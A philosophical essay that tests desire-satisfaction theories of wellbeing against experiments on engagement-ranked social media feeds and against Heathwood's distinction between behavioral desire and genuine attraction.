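The people on the engagement-ranked feed did not post, like or share significantly more than the others. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), they saw more outrage, particularly after the election, but hardly anyone in the experiment interacted with toxic or heated posts. A small number of users wrote most of these posts, and small groups supplied most of the reactions to them. The feed then showed these posts to everybody else. This is a problem for premise 3, the claim that feeds give people more of what *they* engage with, because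 many participants were getting more of what had attracted other people. Their lower enjoyment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people get what attracts them.

### When the hostile posts disappear

If engagement ranking harms people, hostile posts are an obvious possible cause. In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested the effect of hiding them (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2022). They had 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube install a browser extension. For a random subset of these users, the extension hid every post and comment that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

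Over six weeks, the people with the cleaner feeds engaged less. Their daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, as one of the researchers wrote in ProMarket, and an index of time, reactions, posts, clicks and other activity across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. They made up for some of this by spending more time on platforms the extension didn't change, such as Reddit.

The team ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to check whether people value the hostility that evidently draws them in. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments, apparently out of curiosity. The team also asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts. The answers varied with the post, and people wanted more for some toxic posts. Someone can therefore click on a toxic post and still want extra pay to read similar ones.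 A desire theorist would describe this as a conflict between a passing curiosity and a more considered preference.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that measured how people feel after weeks without the hostile posts, which the results above don't show. It included 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit and used standard questionnaires for symptoms of anxiety and depression. After six weeks, people whose feeds lost the toxic posts had symptoms 0.15 SD higher than they would otherwise have been, and the share with at least moderate symptoms had risen by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random in a comparison group had no effect on mental health, so the cause was probably the loss of the toxic posts in particular and not the disruption to the feed.

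The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD. Hostile posts often come from a friend or political ally arguing about something that matters to the reader, and they show that other people are around and care. When a hidden post's politics were clear, it usually came from the reader's own side. People also thought slightly less of themselves compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer strangers behaving badly.

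This doesn't contradict the Twitter audit. A post can make someone angry for a minute and still leave her feeling, over six weeks, that she has company. But it does reverse the pattern that the argument from the gap needs, because when researchers removed toxic posts, engagement fell in one experiment and mental health fell in the other. At least for these posts, engagement may have been a crude measure of something people had reason to want, and a well-meaning designer would have removed it.

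A single experiment with 664 participants is not enough to show that hostile posts are good for people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The much larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which included a ranking that also moved toxic posts down, found no effect on wellbeing across its rankings. The two results do not quite conflict, because people can still find posts that have been moved down the feed, and questions about how often someone feels cheerful can miss changes in symptoms such as poor sleep.

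### Giving up the platform

The best-known evidence that social media makes people feel worse comes from an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' subjective wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. They also spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Afterward they used Facebook less than people who had never left and put a lower value on it, so a price they had named before the break would have been higher than what the service was worth to them.

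In a later experiment, before the 2020 election, deactivating Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram improved it by about 0.04.

These trials measure the effects of using a platform and can't isolate the effect of its ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranking, but she also loses her friends' holiday photographs, the birthday reminders and the arguments, and she stops spending time there. There is some evidence that ranking isn't the main cause. Braghieri and colleagues found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD when Facebook spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006, an effect about as large as the benefit of quitting in 2018. But Facebook didn't launch its News Feed until September 2006, so the students were mostly looking at one another's profiles. Braghieri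 and colleagues think the students were comparing themselves unfavorably with their classmates.

The extra time with friends fits the opportunity-cost reply well, and a desire-satisfaction theorist would expect some improvement from it.

How much 0.09 SD matters depends partly on what it is compared with. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues mention a trial of Headspace, a mindfulness app, which reduced anxiety and depression by 0.46 SD after four weeks. Four weeks without Facebook did about a fifth as much good, although the two trials recruited different people and used different scales. But billions of people use these platforms, so even a small average effect could add up to a lot of unhappiness.

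An average gain of 0.09 SD could also mean either that everyone gained a little or that one person in ten gained 0.9 SD, enough to change how they felt from day to day, while the other nine gained nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires a very large trial.

This is one reason the dispute over social media and teenagers has been so hard to settle. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that began in the early 2010s. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that most of the evidence is correlational, that the correlations are small, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Experiments on adults can't settle the question. Trials that take people off a platform one at a time can't either, because someone who leaves while all her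 friends stay may miss out on a lot that she wouldn't miss if they left together. Small average effects in such trials don't rule out much larger effects on a whole school or a vulnerable minority, but they aren't evidence for them either.

### Where the gap is widest

The experiments found a gap between engagement and wellbeing, but it is uneven and usually small. There is reasonably good evidence that people gain little from extra engagement, at least in life satisfaction. There is much less evidence that engagement ranking leaves people worse off, and most of it concerns passing feelings and political posts.

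The effect of hiding toxic posts also depends on the user and the platform, so removing the same hostile remark could hurt one person and relieve another. In the 2026 experiment, the harm was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends. Democrats and Republicans both ended up noticeably worse off, while independents hardly changed. The harm was also greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from celebrities and organizations.

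Small average effects matter less to the argument against the desire-satisfaction theory than to arguments about how to run a platform, because a single case in which someone got what she wanted and it did her no good at all would refute the theory. But an experiment that averages over thousands of people can't identify such a case. It can show that a group used an app more and reported no improvement, but not that any particular person got exactly what attracted her and gained nothing from it.

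The type of engagement also matters. In a study of X that 404 Media covered, participants mostly liked and reposted. Replies were only 6.8% of their interactions, but they were where the researchers saw a meaningful mismatch between participants' own values and the values in the posts they were responding to. People often reply to what infuriates them, and under X's August 2026 weights, one expected reply to an infuriating post counts as much as ten expected likes on a post that people agree with.

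## How engagement can rise while preferences are served worse

A company that wanted only to satisfy its users' preferences could still build a feed that served them badly, if it judged those preferences by engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a mathematical model. In the model, the platform aims for its users' welfare, not profit, and users do well to the extent that they get what they really prefer. This second assumption is the main claim of desire-satisfaction theory. If a gap between engagement and wellbeing appears even under that assumption, finding one in real life can't by itself refute the theory.

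Their informal example is a guest at a party who eats nearly all the potato chips from a bowl in front of him. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. But the guest may be hoping the host will move the bowl away, even while he reaches for more. If the bowl had contained salad, he would probably have welcomed a refill. A host who sees only an empty bowl can't tell which case it is.

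### Two systems in one user

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and weighs the session against other ways of spending the time. (Kleinberg and colleagues borrow these names from psychology but don't rely on the psychological theory behind them.) Four quantities determine how a session goes. For the woman with the video app, they are:

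- *v*, the average value of a clip to system 2 while she still wants to watch.
- *W*, the value of what she would otherwise do in the time that one clip takes, such as sleep.
- *q*, the span, which is the probability after each clip that system 2 still wants another. Once she has had enough, further clips in that session are worth nothing to her.
- *p*, the "moreishness", which is the probability that a clip appeals to system 1. When one does, she goes on to the next clip automatically, without considering whether to leave.

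While system 2 still wants clips, she watches 1/(1 − q) of them on average and gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a clip fails to appeal to system 1. On average she watches another p/(1 − p) clips, each of which gives her nothing and costs her W. Adding the two parts of the session together gives:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

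These formulas apply to people who use the app. System 2 also decides whether to open it, and correctly predicts how an average session will go. If the expected utility is below zero, the woman doesn't open it and the session length is zero.

Moreishness lengthens sessions and lowers utility. If moreishness (p) is zero and v is greater than W, a longer span raises both session length and utility, so a platform can reasonably treat longer sessions as a sign of more satisfied users.

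### Ten clips on two different feeds

Suppose a clip is worth 2 to the woman while she still wants to watch, and the time it takes is worth 1. The table shows what happens on five feeds.

| Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Clips she wants | Clips after she has had enough | Session length | Utility |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
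| 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With a span of 0.8, she wants five clips regardless of moreishness. As moreishness rises from 0 to 5/6, her sessions grow from five clips to ten and her utility falls from 5 to 0. If moreishness rises any further, she stops opening the app. With a span of 0.9 and no moreishness, she also watches ten clips, but she wants all ten and her utility is 10. A company that sees only session length can't distinguish this feed from the one that gives her no utility.

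Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the zero doesn't depend on these numbers. When only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes session length always leaves the user with no net benefit. Raising moreishness lengthens her sessions for as long as she keeps using the app, so an optimizer raises it until she would do just as well without the app. The company sees steady growth and then a sudden departure, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

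In this model, the platform gives the woman more of what she engages with (premise 3 of the argument from the gap) without making her better off (premise 4). The preference theory is still true, because the model defines her utility by what system 2 prefers. Premise 2 fails because engagement no longer tracks those preferences.

More moreishness can sometimes leave a viewer better off, because clips that are hard to stop watching may also be better clips. Suppose a clip is worth 2 + p, again with a span of 0.8. Raising p from 0 to about 0.55 increases the woman's utility from 5 to about 6.5 and her session from 5 clips to about 6.2. After that, the extra pull lowers her utility by more than the extra quality raises it, and her utility reaches zero when she is watching about 14.5 clips. A company that began with small changes would see engagement and satisfaction rise together, and might go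 on trusting engagement long after satisfaction had started to fall.

The gap can also appear without any impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and less valuable content. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short, simple video would have been enough. Suppose nothing is moreish, and concise videos have a value of 2 and a span of 0.8. The viewer watches five, for a net gain of 5. If padding lowers the value of each video to 1.3 but raises the span to 0.9, she watches ten for a net gain of only 3, even though she leaves exactly when she has had enough.

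But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximizes engagement serves its users nearly as well as it can. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad and more moreish content to junk food. A real platform may well carry both, which may be one reason the measured effects of ranking are so uneven.

Platforms can look for signs of junk food in other data. They can ask people how long they wanted to stay, and the woman would say five clips for one of her ten-clip feeds and ten for the other. They can interrupt the feed with a suggested break, which makes little difference to people who still want to watch but gives the others a chance to leave. They can also count how many people open the app, since longer sessions among fewer users suggest moreishness.

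The model is deliberately simple. It draws every clip independently from the same pool and leaves out habit formation. It also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them, but someone who opens an app for five minutes can end up staying for ninety. A user who underestimates how long the app will keep them could continue opening it even when its expected utility is negative, so the model may understate how badly engagement can serve a person's preferences.

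### The preferences that the model leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume, rather than show, that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. They acknowledge that one could instead describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. System 1 also gets something from the clips, but the utility formula doesn't include it.

Including it could change the result. On the feed with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 5/6, about 8.3 of the ten clips appeal to system 1. If each of these satisfied pulls adds 0.6 to the woman's wellbeing, her total is 5, the same as on the feed with no moreishness. If each adds more, the feed that was worth nothing to her becomes the better of the two. A desire theorist who adds up every satisfied desire has to allow for this.

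Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat one set of a person's preferences as the true ones. They discuss an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day seems a poor reason for choosing differently, but that doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice.

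Infante and colleagues argue that economists who call one of these choices a mistake are imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and never explain that agent's psychology. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. Someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has presumably made a mistake, because prices can be ranked objectively. There is no similar ranking that puts an apple above a Mars bar, or sleep above another clip.

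A desire theorist can still use the model against the argument from the gap, despite this criticism. That argument depends on the gap being incompatible with the theory, so one coherent version of the theory that allows for the gap is enough to answer it. But the model provides no reason to think this version is correct. To show that, the theorist would have to explain why reflection should have authority over impulse.

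### Using an app because everyone else does

Engagement can also mislead when users have no inner conflict. A student may use TikTok because her friends are on it and she would miss too much if only she left, yet prefer that none of them used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). It resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself given what the others do, and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all acted differently.

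They write a person's utility as u(x, X), where x is 1 if she uses the product and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the fraction of other people who use it. If nobody uses it, her utility is zero. For a free product, she is in a trap when:

u(0, X) < u(1, X) < 0

A user caught in this kind of trap would rather use the app than be the one left out, but she would be even better off if the app did not exist. Economists usually assume that a product has no effect on people who don't use it. This assumption sets a non-user's utility, u(0, X), to zero and makes traps impossible by definition.

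In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues looked for traps among American college students, with main samples of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each student to choose between keeping an account active and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money, and repeated the question with different sums. Students knew that the researchers might act on their answers, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

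The questions came in three steps. In the first, everybody else would stay on the platform. In the second, the researchers would also offer the other participating students at the university money to deactivate. In the third, the student chose whether *all* participating students, including herself, should deactivate. Here she could also turn down money to make it happen, which allowed the researchers to measure how much she would pay. The average valuations were:

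| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---:|---:|
| The student deactivates alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student deactivates after others have been asked to do so | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students deactivate | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the standard measure of consumer surplus, which uses only the first step, TikTok was worth $55 a month to these students. Compared with nobody at their university having it, its value to them was negative. By the formula above, the difference between the two figures is the cost of being left out, which is $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. When asked why they still used the platform, students who preferred a world without it most often cited fear of missing out.

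Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. With no money on offer, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose deactivation for everyone, so more than half of the Instagram users preferred to keep things as they were. The median Instagram user would have needed to be paid $10 to accept deactivation for everyone.

Students might have chosen the joint break because they dislike technology companies, or dislike seeing other people on their phones. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps, which do much less to exclude people who don't use them. Students valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but the value remained large and positive.

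The size of the trap is uncertain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users invited to the deactivation study agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. The joint deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Students in the later surveys had put the chance of that at about 45%. When asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, but only 33% of TikTok users did. Many students may want a month's break from TikTok with their classmates without wanting to lose it for good.

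Bursztyn and colleagues emphasize that traps can arise even if people are fully rational and have perfect self-control. Each time a trapped student opens the app, she acts on a real preference for joining her friends there over staying away while they use it. Her activity log accurately records that preference but omits her preference for an option she can't choose on her own.

Someone who thinks a person's good is whatever she chooses can still accept this explanation. In the third step of the experiment, students could choose for everybody, and many chose to switch the platform off. They don't have that option in everyday life. But the trap concerns the platform as a whole, not how it ranks posts. An app that showed posts in date order could trap people in the same way, as long as their friends were on it.

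### A true theory and a bad target

Any theory of wellbeing can be true even if a measure based on it makes a bad target, meaning a quantity that a person or program tries to increase. If a company measured friendship by counting contacts, and its users ended up with thousands of contacts and nobody to talk to, few people would conclude that friendship was worthless.

A measure can be useful as evidence and still fail once someone maximizes it, because maximizing favors the unusual cases where the measure is misleading. Suppose that most feeds have little moreishness, so longer sessions usually do mean more satisfied users, and that a company searches many feeds for the one with the longest sessions. If a clip is worth 2 and the time is worth 1, a feed with a span of 0.9 and no moreishness gives sessions of 10 clips and a utility of 10. A feed with a span of 0.85 and a moreishness of 0.8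 gives sessions of about 10.7 clips and a utility of about 2.7. The company picks the second feed, which gives users less than one extra clip per session and nearly three-quarters less utility.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect that engagement can rise on real platforms while preferences are served worse. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behavior will therefore mostly learn what provokes them. The paper sets out a framework and a research agenda, so it makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't measure its strength.

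Some researchers have looked for a better target without changing the underlying theory. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) propose judging content by whether people come back. In their model, a session makes a return visit more likely through impulsive pull, whose effect fades quickly, and through real usefulness, whose effect fades slowly. The timing of later visits can therefore reveal which kind of session it was. The method worked on simulated data, but the model leaves out long-term addiction. The method would probably also fail in a collective trap, since fear of missing out can bring people back for years.

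Recommending only what people really value can also fail. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, distinguish an item's enrichment, its real value to the user, from its temptation, its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted average of the two and can always do something else instead of following a recommendation, so they may pass over an enriching item that has little immediate appeal. One of the researchers, for example, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

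Suppose a man chooses between options by giving enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation a weight of 0.7. A documentary with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1 scores 3.7. Scrolling on another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, scores 5.9, so if the platform recommends the documentary, he scrolls instead. A good drama with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 7 scores 6.7, so if the platform recommends the drama, he watches it. Recommending the drama leaves him better off, even though the documentary is more enriching, because he gets an enrichment of 6 rather than the 1 he would get from scrolling.

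Users can also try to correct the feed by refusing to engage with what they don't value. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. Suppose someone wants calm music while she works, but her music app keeps suggesting a singer she finds distracting and hard to turn off. If a calm track is worth 10 to her and one by the singer is worth 8, then in the hardest cases it is worthwhile to keep refusing the singer only if she plans more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If she plans less far ahead, she gives in, and the app keeps suggesting what keeps her listening longest. A button for signaling disinterest makes this easier. If the singer's tracks keep her listening twice as long as the calm ones and pressing the button takes almost no effort, she has to plan only about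 three recommendations ahead instead of five.

None of these models specifies which attitude a better target should measure. Anwar and colleagues deliberately leave enrichment open so that it can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or anything else that users genuinely want to optimize. A hedonist could take *v* in the Kleinberg model to be pleasure, and an objective-list theorist could take it to be knowledge or friendship, without changing either formula. Each could explain the gap as well as a desire theorist can.

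Supporters of an attraction-based theory can therefore defend it by distinguishing a theory from a target only if they can name a better kind of attraction than the one engagement records. They also need a reason for choosing it other than that it gives the right answer about feeds. Otherwise, whenever a person got what attracted her and gained nothing, they could say it was the wrong kind of attraction, and no evidence could count against the theory.

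Collective traps are the easier case for attraction-based theories. The students had an ordinary preference about what everyone should do, and many acted on it when the researchers gave them the chance. The woman with the video app is a harder case. At eleven o'clock she wants both to see the next clip and to be asleep, and assigning the second desire to system 2 doesn't explain why it should count for more.

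## Doing something without finding it appealing

A desire theorist might be able to judge between the woman's desire for the next clip and her desire for sleep without assuming that either one expresses her true self. Heathwood proposes asking whether each thing appeals to her. He argues that people can be disposed to get something that doesn't appeal to them at all, and that getting it then does them no good in itself.

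### A visit to a depressed friend

He begins with a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go out for fresh air and the smell of country flowers. As he gets up, a note arrives from a deeply depressed acquaintance who relies on his company. Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart, and says afterward that he didn't want to visit at all.

Someone might reply that he must have wanted to, since nobody forced him and he could have gone for his walk. Heathwood thinks that this person and Gosling are both right, because "want" has two senses. Derek Parfit gave a shorter argument for this. Someone planning a day with a friend can sensibly say, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do," if she would rather they did what the friend wants. If "want" had only one sense, she would be contradicting herself.

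Gosling had a behavioral desire to visit his acquaintance. A behavioral desire is a disposition to act so as to get something, whether or not it appeals to the person. Anyone who does something voluntarily has a stronger behavioral desire to do it than to do any of the alternatives. Gosling felt genuine attraction only toward the walk, the one option that appealed to him. People can voluntarily do things that don't attract them in this sense, and they can turn down whatever attracts them most.

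Behavioral desires and genuine attractions also differ in what determines their strength. The choices a person makes, or would make given the chance, determine how strong her behavioral desires are. If she would pick a clip over a novel and a novel over an early night, her behavioral desire is strongest for the clip and weakest for the early night, though the ranking may not show how far apart they are. The strength of a genuine attraction is how much the thing appeals to her.

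An example that Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman shows how much these measures can differ. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone remark how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees that she wouldn't want that. Judging by what she would give up to prevent it, this desire is among the strongest she has all day, and it is satisfied. But she knows that dinosaurs are extinct, and she feels neither fear nor relief. If choices determined the strength of the desires that matter, overhearing the remark would have done her an enormous amount of good.

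Economists tend to prefer the behavioral sense because they can observe choices. Heathwood answers that making wellbeing easier to measure doesn't make a theory more likely to be true.

### The addict and the radios

Parfit imagined injecting someone with an addictive drug. From then on, the person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection, its after-effects and the desire are neither pleasant nor painful, except that the desire becomes very painful if he has to wait more than an hour. Parfit gives him ample supplies, so he satisfies the desire at once every morning for the rest of his life. A theory that adds up satisfied desires seems to imply that Parfit has done him a great favor. Parfit found this implausible and proposed counting only global desires instead.

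Warren Quinn described a man in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Quinn couldn't see how this state gave the man any reason to turn on radios. Heathwood adds that if the man has no reason to turn them on, doing so presumably doesn't benefit him, since people have some reason to do what benefits them.

Heathwood's reply to Parfit depends on whether the drug appeals to the addict. If it doesn't, the addict is like the man with the radios, who has only a behavioral desire, and satisfying that desire does him no good. If the drug does appeal to him, and its effects still appeal to him while he feels them, it benefits him even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Heathwood accepts this result because the example leaves out most of what makes addiction bad, such as illness, rising doses, worry about the next supply and the loss of other things the person cares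 about. Without those, he thinks, giving someone the drug is more like introducing them to a new food or hobby that they come to love.

The same reply applies to two people who each spend ninety minutes on a video app. One finds nothing on the screen appealing and swipes to the next clip much as the man turns on the next radio. On Heathwood's theory, the clips add nothing to her wellbeing. The other is curious about what is coming and delighted when it is good. If the session doesn't deprive her of anything else she wanted, the theory implies that it is good for her, even if she would prefer to be someone who spends her evenings reading. Their activity logs could be identical, but neither is clearly a person who gets what attracts her and gains nothing, which is what the argument from the gap requires.

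Many sessions fall in between, because people are often attracted to something the feed doesn't provide. Heathwood discusses a man who gives in to a drug that turns out to have no effect. If only the feeling appealed to him, he doesn't get what attracted him. If he is a recovering heroin addict who has come to find the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug appealing, he gets a small benefit from the ritual, even though he doesn't get the high and may hate having given in. Someone who opens an app hoping to laugh, but finds none of the clips funny, also doesn't get what attracted her. If she has also come to enjoy not knowing what the next swipe will bring, she still benefits a little.

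Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, proposes a different test, under which a desire counts only if the person could explain what she sees in its object in a way that makes sense to others. Someone who watches the sunset because the colors are gorgeous passes this test, but someone who watches it out of habit and can't name anything good about it fails. The unenthusiastic scroller would probably fail too, if all she could say was that she always picks up her phone after dinner. But the two tests can give different results. A man might be able to explain why he reads the news every night yet feel no enthusiasm for it, or he might be captivated by videos of carpet cleaning and have no idea why.

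### The last slice of pizza

Heathwood tries to show that his restriction on the desire theory isn't just an ad hoc way to deal with addicts and feeds. He lists more than ten philosophers who drew roughly the same distinction, often while working on other subjects. Gosling was writing about free will, and David Hume had contrasted calm passions with violent ones long before.

He also uses the restriction to explain self-sacrifice, which has nothing to do with compulsion. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so that the friend can have it. You crave it all evening but never regret your choice, because you think you did the right thing. You seem to have given up something good for the friend's sake. Yet if preferences are just dispositions to choose, you got the outcome you most preferred and still prefer, so a desire theory seems to imply that you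 did what was best for yourself. The opportunity-cost reply doesn't help here, because going without one slice doesn't stop you from satisfying other desires later.

On Heathwood's theory you did make a sacrifice, because eating the slice appealed to you and giving it away didn't. Real cases are usually more mixed. Heathwood accepts that if you would have enjoyed watching your friend eat the slice, and felt guilty about taking it yourself, giving it away might have been best for you.

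Mariqueo-Russell (2023) objects in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* that people sometimes sacrifice themselves with enthusiasm. A parent who dies to save their children may feel strongly drawn to doing it and still be making a sacrifice. Heathwood can explain this case by pointing to everything the parent would have enjoyed had they lived. The objection shows that the distinction between kinds of desire doesn't explain every self-sacrifice, but it is still the best explanation of the pizza case.

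The resonance constraint is the most important support for the restriction. Heathwood points out that Railton's words, such as "attractive" and "engage", describe genuine attraction. A man can be disposed to turn on radios and find none of them appealing, which is the kind of alienation Railton had in mind. So a desire theorist who accepts the constraint already has a reason to discount unenthusiastic scrolling, whatever the studies of feeds find.

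Heathwood's quotation of Railton, however, omits the condition that the person be rational and aware, which Kelley restores in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?* With that condition, something can be good for a person who isn't attracted to it now. Railton's wording therefore supports attraction over mere disposition, but it doesn't support the attractions people actually have over the ones they would have if they knew more. The constraint is also only a necessary condition, so it can't show that scrolling with gusto is good for anyone.

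### A chess player who doesn't mind losing

The restriction might exclude too much. Suppose a perfectly cool, rational being has only behavioral desires, is excellent at chess, and wins a game it tries to win. If the win is good for it, then Heathwood is wrong, because satisfying a merely behavioral desire can be good for someone.

Heathwood suspects that people who find this persuasive are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who has a reputation for being emotionless but does find some things appealing and even cries. The chess player in the example takes no joy in winning and doesn't mind losing. It wins the way Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did. Once we imagine it that way, he says, winning no longer seems to do it any good, except perhaps in the thin sense in which an oil change is good for a car.

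A more ordinary case is harder for Heathwood. Mariqueo-Russell mentions people with mild anhedonia, who may feel little enthusiasm for pursuing what they want. Suppose a man with this condition wants his daughter to pass her exams and helps her study every evening, but can't get excited about it. It would be strange if he didn't benefit at all from her passing. Heathwood could say that the man probably feels some attraction, and that even weak attraction counts. But on Heathwood's theory the benefit shrinks along with the enthusiasm, so her success does the man less good than it would have before he became ill, even though he works just as hard and would give up just as much for it.

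Someone who is exhausted or depressed may scroll through a feed without gusto, but she may also cook, work and see friends that way. If nothing appeals to her that evening, the theory gives no reason to think that dinner with a friend would be better for her in itself than the phone. On this theory, dinner could be better only because it might lead to something that does appeal to her, or help her recover her interest in things.

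Mariqueo-Russell also doubts that there are two kinds of desire. A person can start out keen on something, carry on without enthusiasm and then become keen again, while wanting the same thing throughout. This looks more like one desire with two aspects, a motivating one and a felt one. Scrolling fits this description. A woman may enjoy herself at ten o'clock, swipe out of inertia by half past, and enjoy herself again when a favorite comedian appears. But Heathwood's theory can accommodate this. He says that he could equally well treat desire as a single state that varies in how much it influences what a person does and in how strongly she feels it. Wellbeing would then depend on the feeling, so the woman might benefit from twenty minutes of a ninety-minute session.

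### A month of resisting

The restriction could also exclude too little. Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he holds out because he knows they cause cancer. In the behavioral sense, he most wants not to smoke, and he gets what he wants all month. A theory that relies on choices therefore seems to imply that he had a good month, though he would call it dreadful.

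Heathwood's theory implies that the smoker is right. He wants a cigarette badly and with gusto, while not smoking doesn't really appeal to him, so the month without cigarettes is bad in itself, though well worth it for his health. If he had died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking.

Craving therefore counts as genuine attraction, at least when the person finds the thing appealing. Neuroscientists distinguish craving something from enjoying it, which complicates this claim. Genuine attraction need not be calm or wise. On this theory, someone who gives up a video app and longs for it for a month has a bad month, and if she gives in one night, the clips do her some good while they last. The theory discounts compulsive wanting only when the person doesn't find the thing appealing.

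Most people who leave a platform don't seem to have a month like the smoker's. Those who deactivated Facebook in the 2018 experiment felt slightly better on average. That doesn't rule out strong cravings, since more time with friends could have made up for them, and some participants may have felt much worse than others. But it does suggest that many users have no strong attraction to the platform that leaving would frustrate.

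Heathwood has since become less sure about why the smoker's month is bad. In 2019 he said it was bad because the man's attraction to cigarettes went unsatisfied. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (2022), he tentatively concludes that missing out on what attracts you isn't bad in itself, and that the basic harm is getting something you are averse to. One of his examples is a train passenger who hears a rumor that the company will hand out free beer. She would love one, but when the rumor turns out to be false, she isn't at all disappointed. She has missed something good, but it is doubtful that anything bad has happened to her.

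Heathwood admits that the case is difficult, because it can seem worse to want a beer you won't get than to have no interest in beer. He is more confident about the reverse case, in which you avoid something you dislike. He dislikes feeling his shirt tag against his neck, but when he can't feel it, he is no better off than if he didn't care about tags. If avoiding what you are averse to isn't a positive good, then perhaps missing what attracts you isn't a positive harm.

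On this later view, the smoker's month is bad only if he is averse to something in it, such as the craving or going without cigarettes. It seems very likely that he is. Someone who gives up an app for a month may or may not be. If she sometimes thinks fondly of the clips but doesn't mind missing them, she loses a source of benefit but suffers no harm. If she is restless every evening and hates it, the month is bad for her in the same way as the smoker's is for him.

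### Moving toward something or away from something

In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies (2022) argues that desire is often a mixture of attraction and aversion, which affect wellbeing in different ways. If someone is horrified by the idea of being covered in ants but takes it for granted that he won't be, his desire not to be is mostly aversion. If someone daydreams about being on television but doesn't mind that it will probably never happen, his desire is mostly attraction. The values in the table are illustrative, and zero is the wellbeing of a person who doesn't care either way.

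| Desire | If the person gets what he wants | If he doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not to be covered in ants | +1 | −5 |
| To be on television | +5 | −1 |

If desire were a single attitude whose good and bad effects both grew with its strength, it could not produce these numbers. The desire for television would have to be stronger to explain the +5, but then missing out on television should be worse than being covered in ants. Pallies concludes that getting what attracts us is good and getting what we are averse to is bad, while missing what attracts us or escaping what we are averse to makes no difference in itself. The small values in the table come from a little attraction mixed with the aversion and a little aversion mixed with the attraction.

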